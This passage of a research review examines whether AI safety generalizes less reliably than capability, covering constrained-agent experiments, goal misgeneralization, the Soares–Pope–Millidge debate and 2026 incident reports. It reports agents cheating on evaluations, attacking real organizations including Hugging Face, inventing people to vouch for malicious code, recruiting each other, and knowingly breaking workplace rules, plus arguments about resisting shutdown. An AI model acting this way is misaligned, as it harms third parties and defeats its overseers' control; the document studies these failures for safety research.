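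The penalized agent still rarely committed profitable violations under new wordings and allowances. Across three allowances and two wordings, it committed one in 288 attempts, compared with 10 for the original model and 135 for the reward-only agent. With a high allowance, it did 98% of the possible work, compared with 75% for the original model. When Shen gave Allocation new characters, documents and tool names, the penalized agent again committed fewer profitable violations than the other two.

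The penalized agent did slightly worse under a new permission rule, which gave each account its own allowance and barred the agent from using one account's spare requests on another. It committed 3 profitable violations in 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the original model. Counting all violations, profitable or not, the penalized agent had 15, or 16% of attempts, compared with 8% under the old rule. With so few violations, that difference could be due to chance.

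The larger changes came in workflows where the agent processes data and then publishes the result with a valid test report and approval. Partway through, the owner changes the requirements, so an earlier report or approval is no longer valid, although the work is still correct. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

| New workflow | Original model | Reward-only agent | Penalized agent |
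|---|---|---|---|
| Changing requirements | 67% | 53% | 89% |
| Same, set in a warehouse | 77% | 52% | 88% |
| Same, set in financial settlement | 56% | 33% | 83% |
| Same, set in manufacturing | 58% | 35% | 83% |
| Same, set in public services | 27% | 33% | 46% |
| Approval that creates new requirements | Not reported | 27% | 63% |
| Changing requirements and vendor permissions | 42% | 45% | 56% |

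In every row, the penalized agent did all or nearly all of the real work. In the last row, it completed all 64 attempts, 36 safely and 28 with a violation. Its lead over the reward-only agent in that row is 11 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, which is weak evidence that the penalty helped there.

The four settings are useful to compare because they differ only in their descriptions and tool names. The penalized agent completed all of its work in both the warehouse and public services, but its safe completions fell from 88% in the warehouse to 46% in public services. The original model's safe completions fell from 77% to 27%, so the weakness existed before the training. Perhaps the public-services descriptions made it harder to recognize that an approval had expired.

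These results favor the claim that safety generalizes less reliably than competence, though the tests made safety failures easier to detect than competence failures. All three agents completed all the work in the first and last rows, so those tasks were too easy to reveal a loss of competence, while every workflow included a tempting violation. A violation also still counts if the agent later renews its report, whereas the agent can complete unfinished work at any time before the end.

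### Where it did not

Rule-following transferred worst from Validation to Allocation tasks. A penalized agent trained only on Validation broke no rules in 48 attempts at Validation tasks. On Allocation tasks, it broke rules in 27 of 48 attempts, compared with 29 for the original model. On a second set of Allocation tasks, both broke rules in 39 of 62 attempts. The penalized agent committed slightly fewer profitable violations than the original model, with 12 compared to 15 on the first Allocation set and 17 compared to 20 on the second.

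Its competence hardly changed either. With wider permission on the first set, it did 0.644 of the possible work, compared with 0.627 for the original model. So this isn't a case in which skill transferred and safety didn't. The penalized agent did better than the reward-only one, which Shen presents as protection. Much of that gap exists because reward-only training on Validation made the reward-only agent worse at Allocation than the original model, with 36 violations and 0.559 of the work done.

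The two tasks need different kinds of restraint. On Validation, the agent has to check that a report is current, while on Allocation it has to keep a running total. Knowing how to do one doesn't obviously help with the other, but the agent trained on running totals did improve on the changing-requirements workflow, so different rules don't always prevent transfer.

Violations can also spread to new tasks. After reward-only training on other tasks, an agent replaced truthful test reports with handwritten ones in 2 of 24 attempts at a reporting task it had never practiced. The original model never did this. In both cases, the agent repaired everything and broke only the rule about how to produce the evidence.

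Each comparison uses one trained agent of each kind. Shen's error estimates cover variation between tasks but not between training runs, so a second run might transfer differently. Shen also leaves open whether the effect grows or shrinks in larger models.

### Fixes for alignment failures on unseen tests

Other training methods target general failings rather than breaches of a particular permission. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten such failings, including deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failing at a time. They proposed a method, used it to train a small language model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

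For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

If a model is honest in 60% of test cases and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero.

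Chen and colleagues then tested the methods on a benchmark that the agents had never encountered, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failings. The selected methods also helped in almost all simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. This suggests that varied training matters. Similarly, demonstrations of many tasks helped Kim and colleagues' method infer the right constraint.

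These results are encouraging for safety training, but they provide little evidence about whether safety or competence fails first. A method passes the held-out test if it beats the untrained model, even if it keeps only part of its improvement on the familiar benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured general ability on three fixed benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and disqualified methods that clearly reduced it. Disqualifying those methods is sensible if the aim is a usable fix, but it removes cases in which the training damaged competence. Most of the tests also measure what a model writes in a conversation rather than what an agent does with tools.

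*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the form of requests but not their meaning often sharply increased safety failures while leaving models about as useful.

### Agents that broke limits in 2026

Several reports from 2026 count how often more capable agents broke limits, mostly in tests of their hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two of them. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models tested tried to solve challenges by forbidden or out-of-scope means. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives the number of runs per model.

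AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes more serious behavior, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations across 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three break-ins at real organizations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The largest incident was in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines that incident for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research.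 The table also includes Chen and colleagues' research agents, some of which broke their rules too.

| Agents and conduct | Cases | Out of | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, unsanctioned action against real targets | 9 | 43 runs | 21% | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same | 1 | 35 runs | 3% | AISI |
| Five other models, the same | 0 | 44 runs | 0% | AISI |
| GPT-5.4, attempted cheating | About 67 | 475 runs | 14.1% | The Decoder and Cloud Security Alliance |
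| Automated researchers, cheating | About 38 | 1,601 runs | 2.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude models, break-ins at real organizations | 3 | 141,006 runs | 0.002% | Help Net Security |
| OpenAI agents, joining the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | About 1,200 agents on a shared message board | 58% | Wijk and colleagues |

The shares depend heavily on the denominator. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few percent joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that were active on the message board once the attack was under way, more than 90% joined. Anthropic's 141,006 runs presumably include many in which the agent could not reach the internet. Among runs with internet access, the share could be much higher than 0.002%.

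Many of the cases also weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the activity AISI found, and later agents reused accounts it left behind. The OpenAI agents recruited one another. When agents influence each other, a single initial failure can lead to many violations.

It is unclear whether training had taught the agents the limits they broke. AISI didn't tell them to avoid social engineering or to restrict their use of the internet, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in the Hugging Face attack realized that their actions were out of scope and unethical, but that doesn't prove that training had penalized such actions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced this behavior.

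The incidents also don't show that conditions were out of distribution. An agent may have met similar hacking challenges in training and earned reward for unauthorized shortcuts, as Shen's reward-only agents did. It would then be repeating what it had learned rather than failing to generalize a restraint. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and it thinks the details of training matter a great deal. However, AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking, so its agents lacked a safeguard they would normally have in public use.

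Some agents were also wrong about their situation. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems but kept attacking. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. An agent that would obey a rule if it knew the facts can still break it because of a mistaken belief about its surroundings, as with the Waymo car that misjudged a school bus.

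The reports also contain little information about ordinary task failure. An agent that gives up causes no incident, and AISI's account of the 122 runs gives no success rate. Many of the OpenAI agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, on which the best an agent can do is fail without breaking the rules. Faulty instructions also led some of AISI's agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI found similar conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the faulty instructions explain only part of this conduct.

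## The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment

Some alignment researchers expect that, as AI systems improve, they will often keep their skills in new situations but stop doing what their designers want. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made the best-known case for this in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He argued that capabilities generalize better than alignment, and that any workable plan for aligning advanced AI will probably have to deal with the difference.

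In this debate, capabilities are what a system can do, such as predict, plan and invent. Alignment is whether it uses those abilities for what its designers want. Capability is broader than task competence, which depends on the reward. A delivery robot that drives expertly to the wrong address is capable but earns a low return.

### Feedback for beliefs but not for goals

Soares observes that very different training tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so he expects training to pull systems toward good thinking from many starting points. Wrong predictions also have consequences, or as his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, "reality hits back" (quoted in Byrnes, 2025, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*). For example, an engineer with false beliefs about steel builds a bridge that falls down, whatever the bridge is for.

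Nothing comparable corrects a wrong goal, according to this argument, which continues as follows:

1. Good thinking is useful for almost any goal, so a system can become much better at it without moving any closer to the goal its designers intended.
2. Many goals fit the same behavior in training. An assistant that aims to help people and one that aims for high ratings may give identical answers as long as the raters judge well.
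3. New abilities give the system new options, and the goals then lead to different behavior. An assistant that aims for high ratings might find a way to alter them.
4. Restraints can become obstacles. A system can achieve almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, so a capable one has a reason to get around its training to accept shutdown.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written in 2026 at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates the contrast with two flawed models. One has learned from a quirk in its training data that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When it uses a logarithm to model a suspension bridge in a storm, the result conflicts with its other calculations, so it finds and fixes the error. The other model was supposed to learn kindness, but its training also rewarded flattery, and it came to value making people dependent on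 it. It may notice this desire, but no failed calculation shows that the desire is wrong, so whether it keeps the desire depends on what else it values.

The essay also argues that mistakes in training a model's capabilities do less harm than mistakes in training its values. If engineers accidentally train a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it still learns something useful. But if raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, training favors flattery over sincerity, and the model is misaligned before it meets any unfamiliar conditions.

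The contrast between beliefs and goals is less sharp in practice. Byrnes notes that chess programs and formal proof checkers get perfect feedback, while people who work on law, military strategy or economics don't. People can also correct a system's goals by retraining it or switching it off. The Goodfire essay accepts this, and its argument mainly concerns small errors in values that remain when supervision ends or the system evades it.

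### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that spread, and our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire because these led to surviving children. When humans later learned to reason about genes, they didn't make spreading their own genes their goal. They invented condoms and kept enjoying good food. Their abilities generalized far enough to land people on the moon, but their behavior no longer matched what selection had favored.

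He expects something similar in AI and calls it a "sharp left turn". In his story, a fictional company called OpenMind trains its systems in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes good at subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering. Its training to accept shutdown stops working, although its training to reason accurately still works.

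The sharp left turn combines several predictions that could be true or false separately:

- A system's abilities will extend to many fields at about the same time.
- This will happen suddenly.
- Methods that kept earlier systems aligned will stop working.
- People won't be able to fix the problem in time.

A gap between capabilities and alignment could open slowly over several generations of models, so the claim about generalization doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities. A sudden jump wouldn't prove the claim either, since alignment might improve at the same time. Soares links the two, expecting the gap to appear once capabilities start to generalize very well. Byrnes also expects a transition, but thinks it will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

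### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) provide the closest early laboratory case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO on simple video games, then changed the games to separate the intended goal from something that had always accompanied it.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test, it was elsewhere but still reachable. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

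In the training levels, an agent that ran to the end always got the coin, so training rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally. More levels of the same kind wouldn't have changed that. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, agents pursued it much more often in the test. A small drop in average reward was apparently enough, since an agent that always ran right would average 9.8 points in this training instead of 10, ignoring deaths and coins collected by accident.

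Langosco and colleagues ran three other experiments of this kind:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner didn't fully solve the problem, and the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, in 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape rather than the color.
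- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. To distinguish it from a loss of skill, they compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. The other is that it is a "device", a policy that doesn't optimize anything. With $\eta$ for the prior probability of each reward function or device $d$, the probabilities of the path are

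$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent's reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}>p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, meaning that its behavior is more likely to come from an agent pursuing a goal than from a device without one. Suppose an agent on a grid moves right ten times in a row. A device that picks one of four directions at random would do this about once in a million attempts. An agent whose goal is to go right, and which moves right 90% of the time, would do it 35% of the time. Even with a prior probability of only 1% for that goal, the goal-directed explanation is over 3,000 times as likely. Nobody can calculate these probabilities for realistic agents, so Langosco and colleagues tested the definition only in a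 simple grid world.

The experiments prove that an agent can keep its skills without pursuing the intended goal, but not that this usually happens, because the researchers deliberately made the wrong goal fit the training data. "Go right" also describes behavior and may not correspond to anything like a desire inside the network. Agents that had always found the coin at the end during training still collected misplaced coins somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see them would have. Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the system that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

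### Later tests with language models

The *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) applies a similar design to language models. It gives a model examples of human preferences in which a deeper value always accompanies a superficial feature, then tests the model on choices where the two conflict. For instance, the preferred answer might always be honest and formal, and the model would then choose between an honest casual answer and a dishonest formal one. A model that always follows the value scores 1, and one that always follows the superficial feature scores 0.

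In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment showing directly that the same training behavior can fit different values. Researchers first trained two models on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences. One model's documents justified the preferences by affordability, and the other's by pro-American values. Both models then received identical training on which cheeses to prefer, but each generalized toward the value in its own documents. This supports the second step of the argument. It also gives some reason for optimism, because the developers influenced which value each model learned.

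OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from midtraining, a stage between a model's initial training on general text and its later fine-tuning. OpenAI trained one version of a model on documents about aligned AI and another on documents about misaligned AI. The two versions behaved differently in tests similar to this training, but the difference shrank as the tests became less similar and nearly vanished in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. OpenAI describes these as early negative results. They show that one way of teaching alignment did not generalize far, but testing Soares's claim would also require measuring how far skills taught in the same way generalize.

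### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the analogy with evolution. Before human culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died, and only genes passed to the next generation. Yet a brain may update itself more than a billion times in the 20 years it takes evolution to make one small change. Once culture let people keep even a little of what they learned, progress sped up enormously. AI developers don't throw away learning on this scale, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden progress.

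He also denies that modern humans are an example of a trained system in a new environment. A person born today has a new brain that learns from modern surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs. Comparing them is like comparing two robots trained in different cities, which tells us little about how a robot trained in one city would behave in the other.

Pope expects alignment methods to mostly keep working as capabilities improve. He thinks that if training on human feedback works for one kind of language model, engineers can probably adapt it to the next. He proposes testing this by combining an alignment method with an advance in capabilities and checking whether the method becomes less effective. He is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, since that could gradually change their values.

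Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that evolution is a poor comparison but thinks Soares's concern remains valid without it. He imagines a designer called Ev who gives early humans sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, then leaves them alone for 100,000 years. When she returns, they are drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video game worlds. In this analogy, each person's learning corresponds to AI training and Ev to the programmers, so the objection about wasted learning no longer applies.

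Ev, the designer who stands in for evolution, might still be fairly satisfied with how humans turned out. Byrnes cites replies by Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who both dispute that humanity has abandoned evolution's goal. Most people still want children, and humans haven't gone extinct. Whether this counts as success depends on what Ev wanted, which nobody can check because she is fictional. The example shows that a designer can be surprised, but that isn't enough to support Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

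### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

Beren Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, saying that it is easier to learn what people value than how to achieve it. Byrnes gives the example that he doesn't know how to make a plague but is certainly against one. He can therefore have a preference about something far beyond his abilities. An AI that learned people's preferences could likewise apply them to technologies nobody has invented.

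Millidge gives several reasons:

- Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. It can be a small addition to a much larger network, which suggests that judging is the easier part. Language models also seem to judge ethical situations about as well as people do.
- Checking is often easier than finding. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding those factors from 8,051 takes a search.
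- An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it. Uncertainty about how to reach a goal is harder to handle, because being cautious doesn't tell the AI what to do.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it.
- Adults have far more trouble achieving good outcomes than recognizing them.

These are good reasons to expect an advanced AI to know what people value, but they don't contradict Soares's argument. He wrote in 2022 that a model's ability to answer moral questions is weak evidence about alignment, because a model can know the right answer without acting on it. Similarly, humans can learn exactly what natural selection favored and still not care about it.

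Millidge acknowledges part of this problem. He says he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in a system that acts partly on learned habits instead of planning every action. He also warns that an AI optimizing directly against a reward model may find cases the model scores wrongly, which is the selection effect Smith and Winkler described.

Part of Millidge's evidence is also out of date. In 2024, he cited the struggles of AI agents as a sign that acting in the world is harder than understanding values. By 2026, the agents in Shen's changed workflows were completing nearly all of their work but breaking rules in many attempts.

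### Autonomy and supervision

According to Byrnes, the two sides disagree partly because they picture different systems. Optimists tend to imagine an AI that works closely with people, who can say what they think of a shared discovery before anyone acts on it. Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an AI that makes discoveries by itself for a long time.

Byrnes describes such an AI as generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper can do the same, and after a month they know more than when they went in. Each discovery also changes what a system can do next. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, because the system's conditions can become unfamiliar without anyone moving it to a new environment.

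Byrnes expects skill to survive this kind of shift because the same way of testing ideas works in physics and biology. He thinks alignment might survive too, if the system has a robust motivation to be helpful. But that motivation would have to last while the system repeatedly changed how it understood the world, and he says we have no precedent for this. He leans pessimistic but doesn't claim that failure is certain.

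He also doubts that close supervision will last. In January 2025, he wrote that public AI models couldn't do the whole cycle to any significant degree, so people had to supply the missing parts, but he warned that this might not hold for long. That judgment is now almost two years old. Once AI systems need less help, he expects people to leave more of the work to them.

### What each side predicts

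Soares's claim predicts that, as conditions become less familiar, a system will stop pursuing the intended goal before it loses its skill. Testing this requires a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose an agent in CoinRun collects the coin in 95 of 100 familiar levels. In 100 levels with misplaced coins, it collects the coin in 20 and runs past it to the end in 70 others. Its skill has hardly changed, since it got through 90 levels unharmed, but its return has dropped by 79%, which looks like a collapse of task competence.

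The last column of the table follows from each argument and isn't a test that its proponent has agreed to.

| Position | Skill in new conditions | Alignment in new conditions | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Extends far beyond training | Fails once skill extends far enough | Very general systems that remain aligned without new methods |
| Pope | Extends mainly where training data do | Mostly survives gains in capability | Alignment methods that often stop working after such gains |
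| Millidge | Harder to extend than values | Judgments of outcomes remain reliable | Competent systems that often misjudge unfamiliar outcomes |
| Byrnes | Extends far once systems can build on their own ideas | Depends on how long they do so without supervision | Alignment that stays stable through long autonomous work |

The Goodfire essay's argument also implies that if conditions change once and then stay the same, a system should gradually correct its mistaken beliefs and plans but keep its mistaken values. Researchers could test this by measuring both kinds of error on the first day and again after a month. The test only makes sense for a system that can learn or reason during use, because a frozen policy cannot correct either kind.

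Testing Millidge's argument requires measuring both whether a system recognizes a bad outcome and whether it avoids causing it. If recognition fails first in unfamiliar conditions, he is probably wrong. If the system still recognizes the outcome but causes it anyway, he is right that values are easy to learn, and Soares is right that learning them isn't enough.

Good behavior in current systems would do little to change Soares's mind, because he predicted that AI would improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn. He admits it is inconvenient that skeptics may remain skeptical until it is too late. He says he might reconsider if capabilities passed certain thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't specify those thresholds.

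*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, draws a more optimistic conclusion from current systems. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, but they can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI with strange internal drives might behave safely in new situations, as many current systems already do. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more cautious, because people can still review what today's models do, and the difficult cases are the ones they can't review. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that nobody can safely and directly test whether an advanced AI has safe motivations, because a realistic test would have to give the system a real opportunity to do serious harm.

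## What experiments with explicit costs can show about alignment

To use results from constrained robots as evidence about advanced AI systems, researchers would have to establish four claims:

1. Constrained agents tend to break their limits before they fail at their tasks.
2. They do so because of what they learned to avoid or how much weight they give to harm, and not just because they mispredict the physics.
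3. The same thing happens when developers never write the cost down.
4. It also happens in systems with much more general knowledge.

The evidence so far on whether limits fail first is mixed. Even if it were clear, the other three claims would need separate evidence.

### Exact costs and inferred ones

In the robot experiments, the simulator calculated the designers' cost function exactly at every training step. Nobody has a comparable function for misleading advice. Language model developers mostly rely on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, which can be wrong.

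This difference also affects how researchers test for failures. If a robot breaks its limit in new conditions, they can detect the violation with the same function they used in training. If a language model gives harmful advice on an unfamiliar subject, they may have only another rating to go by, perhaps from someone who knows little about the subject. That rater may see a failure to generalize where there is none, or miss a real one.

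Still, only the designers see the formula for an explicit cost. The agent gets a number after each step and has to learn from many of these numbers which situations are dangerous. If every hazard in training was red, the agent can't tell from the numbers whether the color matters. Constrained robots and language models therefore both learn from labeled examples, though the robots' labels are much more accurate.

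### Three causes of a violation

An agent can break a limit in new conditions because it mispredicts what its action will do, because it has learned a wrong proxy for the cost, or because it predicts the harm and accepts it. The first is a failure of competence that happens to cause harm, and only the other two resemble misalignment.

In an agent that plans, each cause corresponds to a separate part of the calculation. Suppose the agent chooses the plan with the highest value of

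$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_t-\lambda\,\hat c_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat p$ is its model of the dynamics, $\hat c$ is its learned estimate of the cost and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to cost. Engineers can then test for each cause:

- **Misprediction.** Replace $\hat p$ with the true dynamics and change nothing else. If the agent now stays within its limit, misprediction caused the violation.
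- **Wrong stand-in.** Replace $\hat c$ with the true cost function. If that removes the violation, the agent had learned to avoid the wrong thing.
- **Accepted harm.** Check whether the agent's own plan already included the harm before it acted. If so, raise $\lambda$. If the agent then picks a safer plan, it had an alternative and gave it up for reward.

Several parts can be wrong at once, so engineers should also try these corrections in combination. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that correcting only the dynamics could make matters worse. If the reward model is biased, better predictions let the agent plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

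Most trained policies turn observations directly into actions and have no separate parts to replace, so engineers have to change the environment instead. They can restore the physics used in training, separate the hazards from whatever accompanied them in training, or remove the reward for causing harm.

An ordinary constrained agent can accept too much harm even when its predictions and cost function are correct. Suppose a delivery robot learns to trade harm for time at a fixed rate, cutting through a crowd whenever this saves at least a minute, and each shortcut has an expected cost of 0.1. In the training city, 10% of trips offer such a shortcut, so the average cost per trip is 0.01, exactly the limit its designers set. In a new city, 40% of trips do, and the same rule raises the average cost to 0.04.

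### A skidding car and an agent that avoids red

Suppose a race car is trained in a simulator that ignores how tires slide, as in one of As and colleagues' tests. In the simulator, the car can brake at 4.5 m/s², which would stop it from 3 m/s in 1 meter. In reality it slows at only 3 m/s² and needs 1.5 meters. If it starts braking 1.2 meters from an obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 1.3 m/s.

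If the car had the true dynamics, it would brake earlier. Correcting the cost function would change nothing, because it already assigns the right cost to a crash. Raising $\lambda$ wouldn't help either, because the predicted cost is zero. The car crashes because it mispredicts, so the crash isn't evidence about alignment.

The diagnosis is harder if the car predicts a small chance of a crash. Raising $\lambda$ would then make it slow down even if its main problem was underestimating the risk. SPiDR also made As and colleagues' car safer by adding to the cost. We therefore can't infer the cause from a remedy that works, so the test for accepted harm starts with the agent's own prediction.

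Now suppose an agent has to cross rooms that contain broken glass. In training the glass was always red, but in the test it is blue. These results are invented:

| Object in the agent's way | Encounters in which the agent touches it |
|---|---|
| Red glass | 2% |
| Blue glass | 60% |
| Blue glass, with the true dynamics supplied | 60% |
| The same glass in the same places, painted red | 3% |
| Harmless red cushions | 2% |
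| Harmless blue boxes that block the way | 4% |

Giving the agent the true dynamics makes no difference, so the cause isn't misprediction of its own movements. The agent can steer around the glass, since it does so when the glass is painted red. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the system must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting but pursue another one. The agent also avoids the red cushions, even though they are harmless. A single proxy goal, "avoid red", explains its behavior in both training and the test, which is the criterion in *CoinRun* (2023).

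The agent bumps into the blue boxes less often than into the blue glass, so it can probably detect blue objects. In this respect it resembles Langosco and colleagues' game-playing agents, which ran skillfully past the coin. But it isn't indifferent to harm in any deep sense, because its training contained no information about whether blue glass was dangerous.

### Agents that write down the harm first

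Language-model agents are easier to test for accepted harm, because researchers can read their reasoning and ask them questions. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks in which the danger becomes apparent only when facts from different screens are combined. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

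Across ten configurations of general-purpose models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, agents took the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to 1.1–22.0%. The agents had nearly always opened the decisive page, and they recognized the danger when asked about the same screens.

Asking an agent about a danger draws its attention to the danger, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent predicted the harm while it was working. The reasoning it wrote during the task is better evidence. One DeepSeek model stated the conflict before confirming the action in 81–87% of its harmful runs. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when persistent agents broke documented workplace rules. In 87 of the 98 violations in its judged sample, the agent had written the rule down before acting. The most common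 reason for overriding a rule was the user's goal.

These agents seem to have predicted the harm, or at least the violation, and acted anyway. But Zhou and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the safety limits with budget limits. Facts on the screen often failed to influence the agents' actions there too, and safety facts influenced them somewhat more often than budget facts did. So part of the failure is a general weakness in using information.

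Researchers can also change the pressure on an agent without changing its information. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents that found no permitted way to finish a task broke a constraint when the task was urgent but refused when it wasn't. The paper concludes that the violation isn't a capability failure.

Some agents may cheat because they misjudge what the user wants. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with the tests their code had to pass. After one added sentence clarified whether the instructions or the tests had priority, no agent cheated in 280 episodes. Such a mistake is closer to a wrong stand-in than to accepted harm.

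### A household robot with a cost limit

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a much more general system under an explicit cost limit. They started with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It had already learned household tasks by imitation in simulation. They then trained it further using the Lagrangian method, assigning a cost to five kinds of unsafe event, such as disturbing fragile objects or touching dangerous equipment.

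The cost limit was 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a version of the same model trained on reward alone, or about 2.3 for the task of finding an object in a house. The agent started out competent and within its limit, which few of the agents in earlier sections did. The table shows how it did on this task under various changes, with the task floor at 90% of its original success rate.

| Change | Success | Average cost | Outcome |
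|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 1.85 | Both hold |
| Colors of walls, floors and other surfaces | 80.4% | 3.10 | Only safety fails |
| Lighting | 83.3% | 2.49 | Only safety fails |
| Materials of objects | 83.9% | 2.98 | Only safety fails |
| Colors, lighting and materials | 81.7% | 3.21 | Only safety fails |
| Random noise in the images | 82.0% | 2.64 | Only safety fails |
| Different sentence structure | 82.9% | 3.96 | Only safety fails |
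| Synonyms in the instruction | 74.9% | 2.51 | Both fail |
| Flipped images | 62.8% | 3.54 | Both fail |
| Garbled instruction | 29.6% | 2.55 | Both fail |
| Reordered instruction | 19.5% | 1.29 | Only the task fails |
| Unfamiliar kinds of building | 39% | 1.0 | Only the task fails |

This is some of the best evidence that safety can fail before task competence. With all three visual changes, success fell by a relative 5.5% while cost rose by 73%. If we divide the rise in cost by FLaRe's cost instead, it is 11%, which still looks larger than the fall in success.

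However, several of the classifications are fragile. If the floor were 95% of the original success rate, three of the six cases where only safety failed would count as failures of both safety and task competence. The paper also reports what seem to be three measurements of the agent's cost in familiar conditions, ranging from 1.77 to 1.92. The three smallest violations exceed the limit by only slightly more than this 0.15 spread.

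Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned safety generalizes robustly, because even the highest cost in the table is far below FLaRe's 12.4 in familiar conditions. The agent did remain much safer than one with no cost limit, but it no longer stayed within its own limit.

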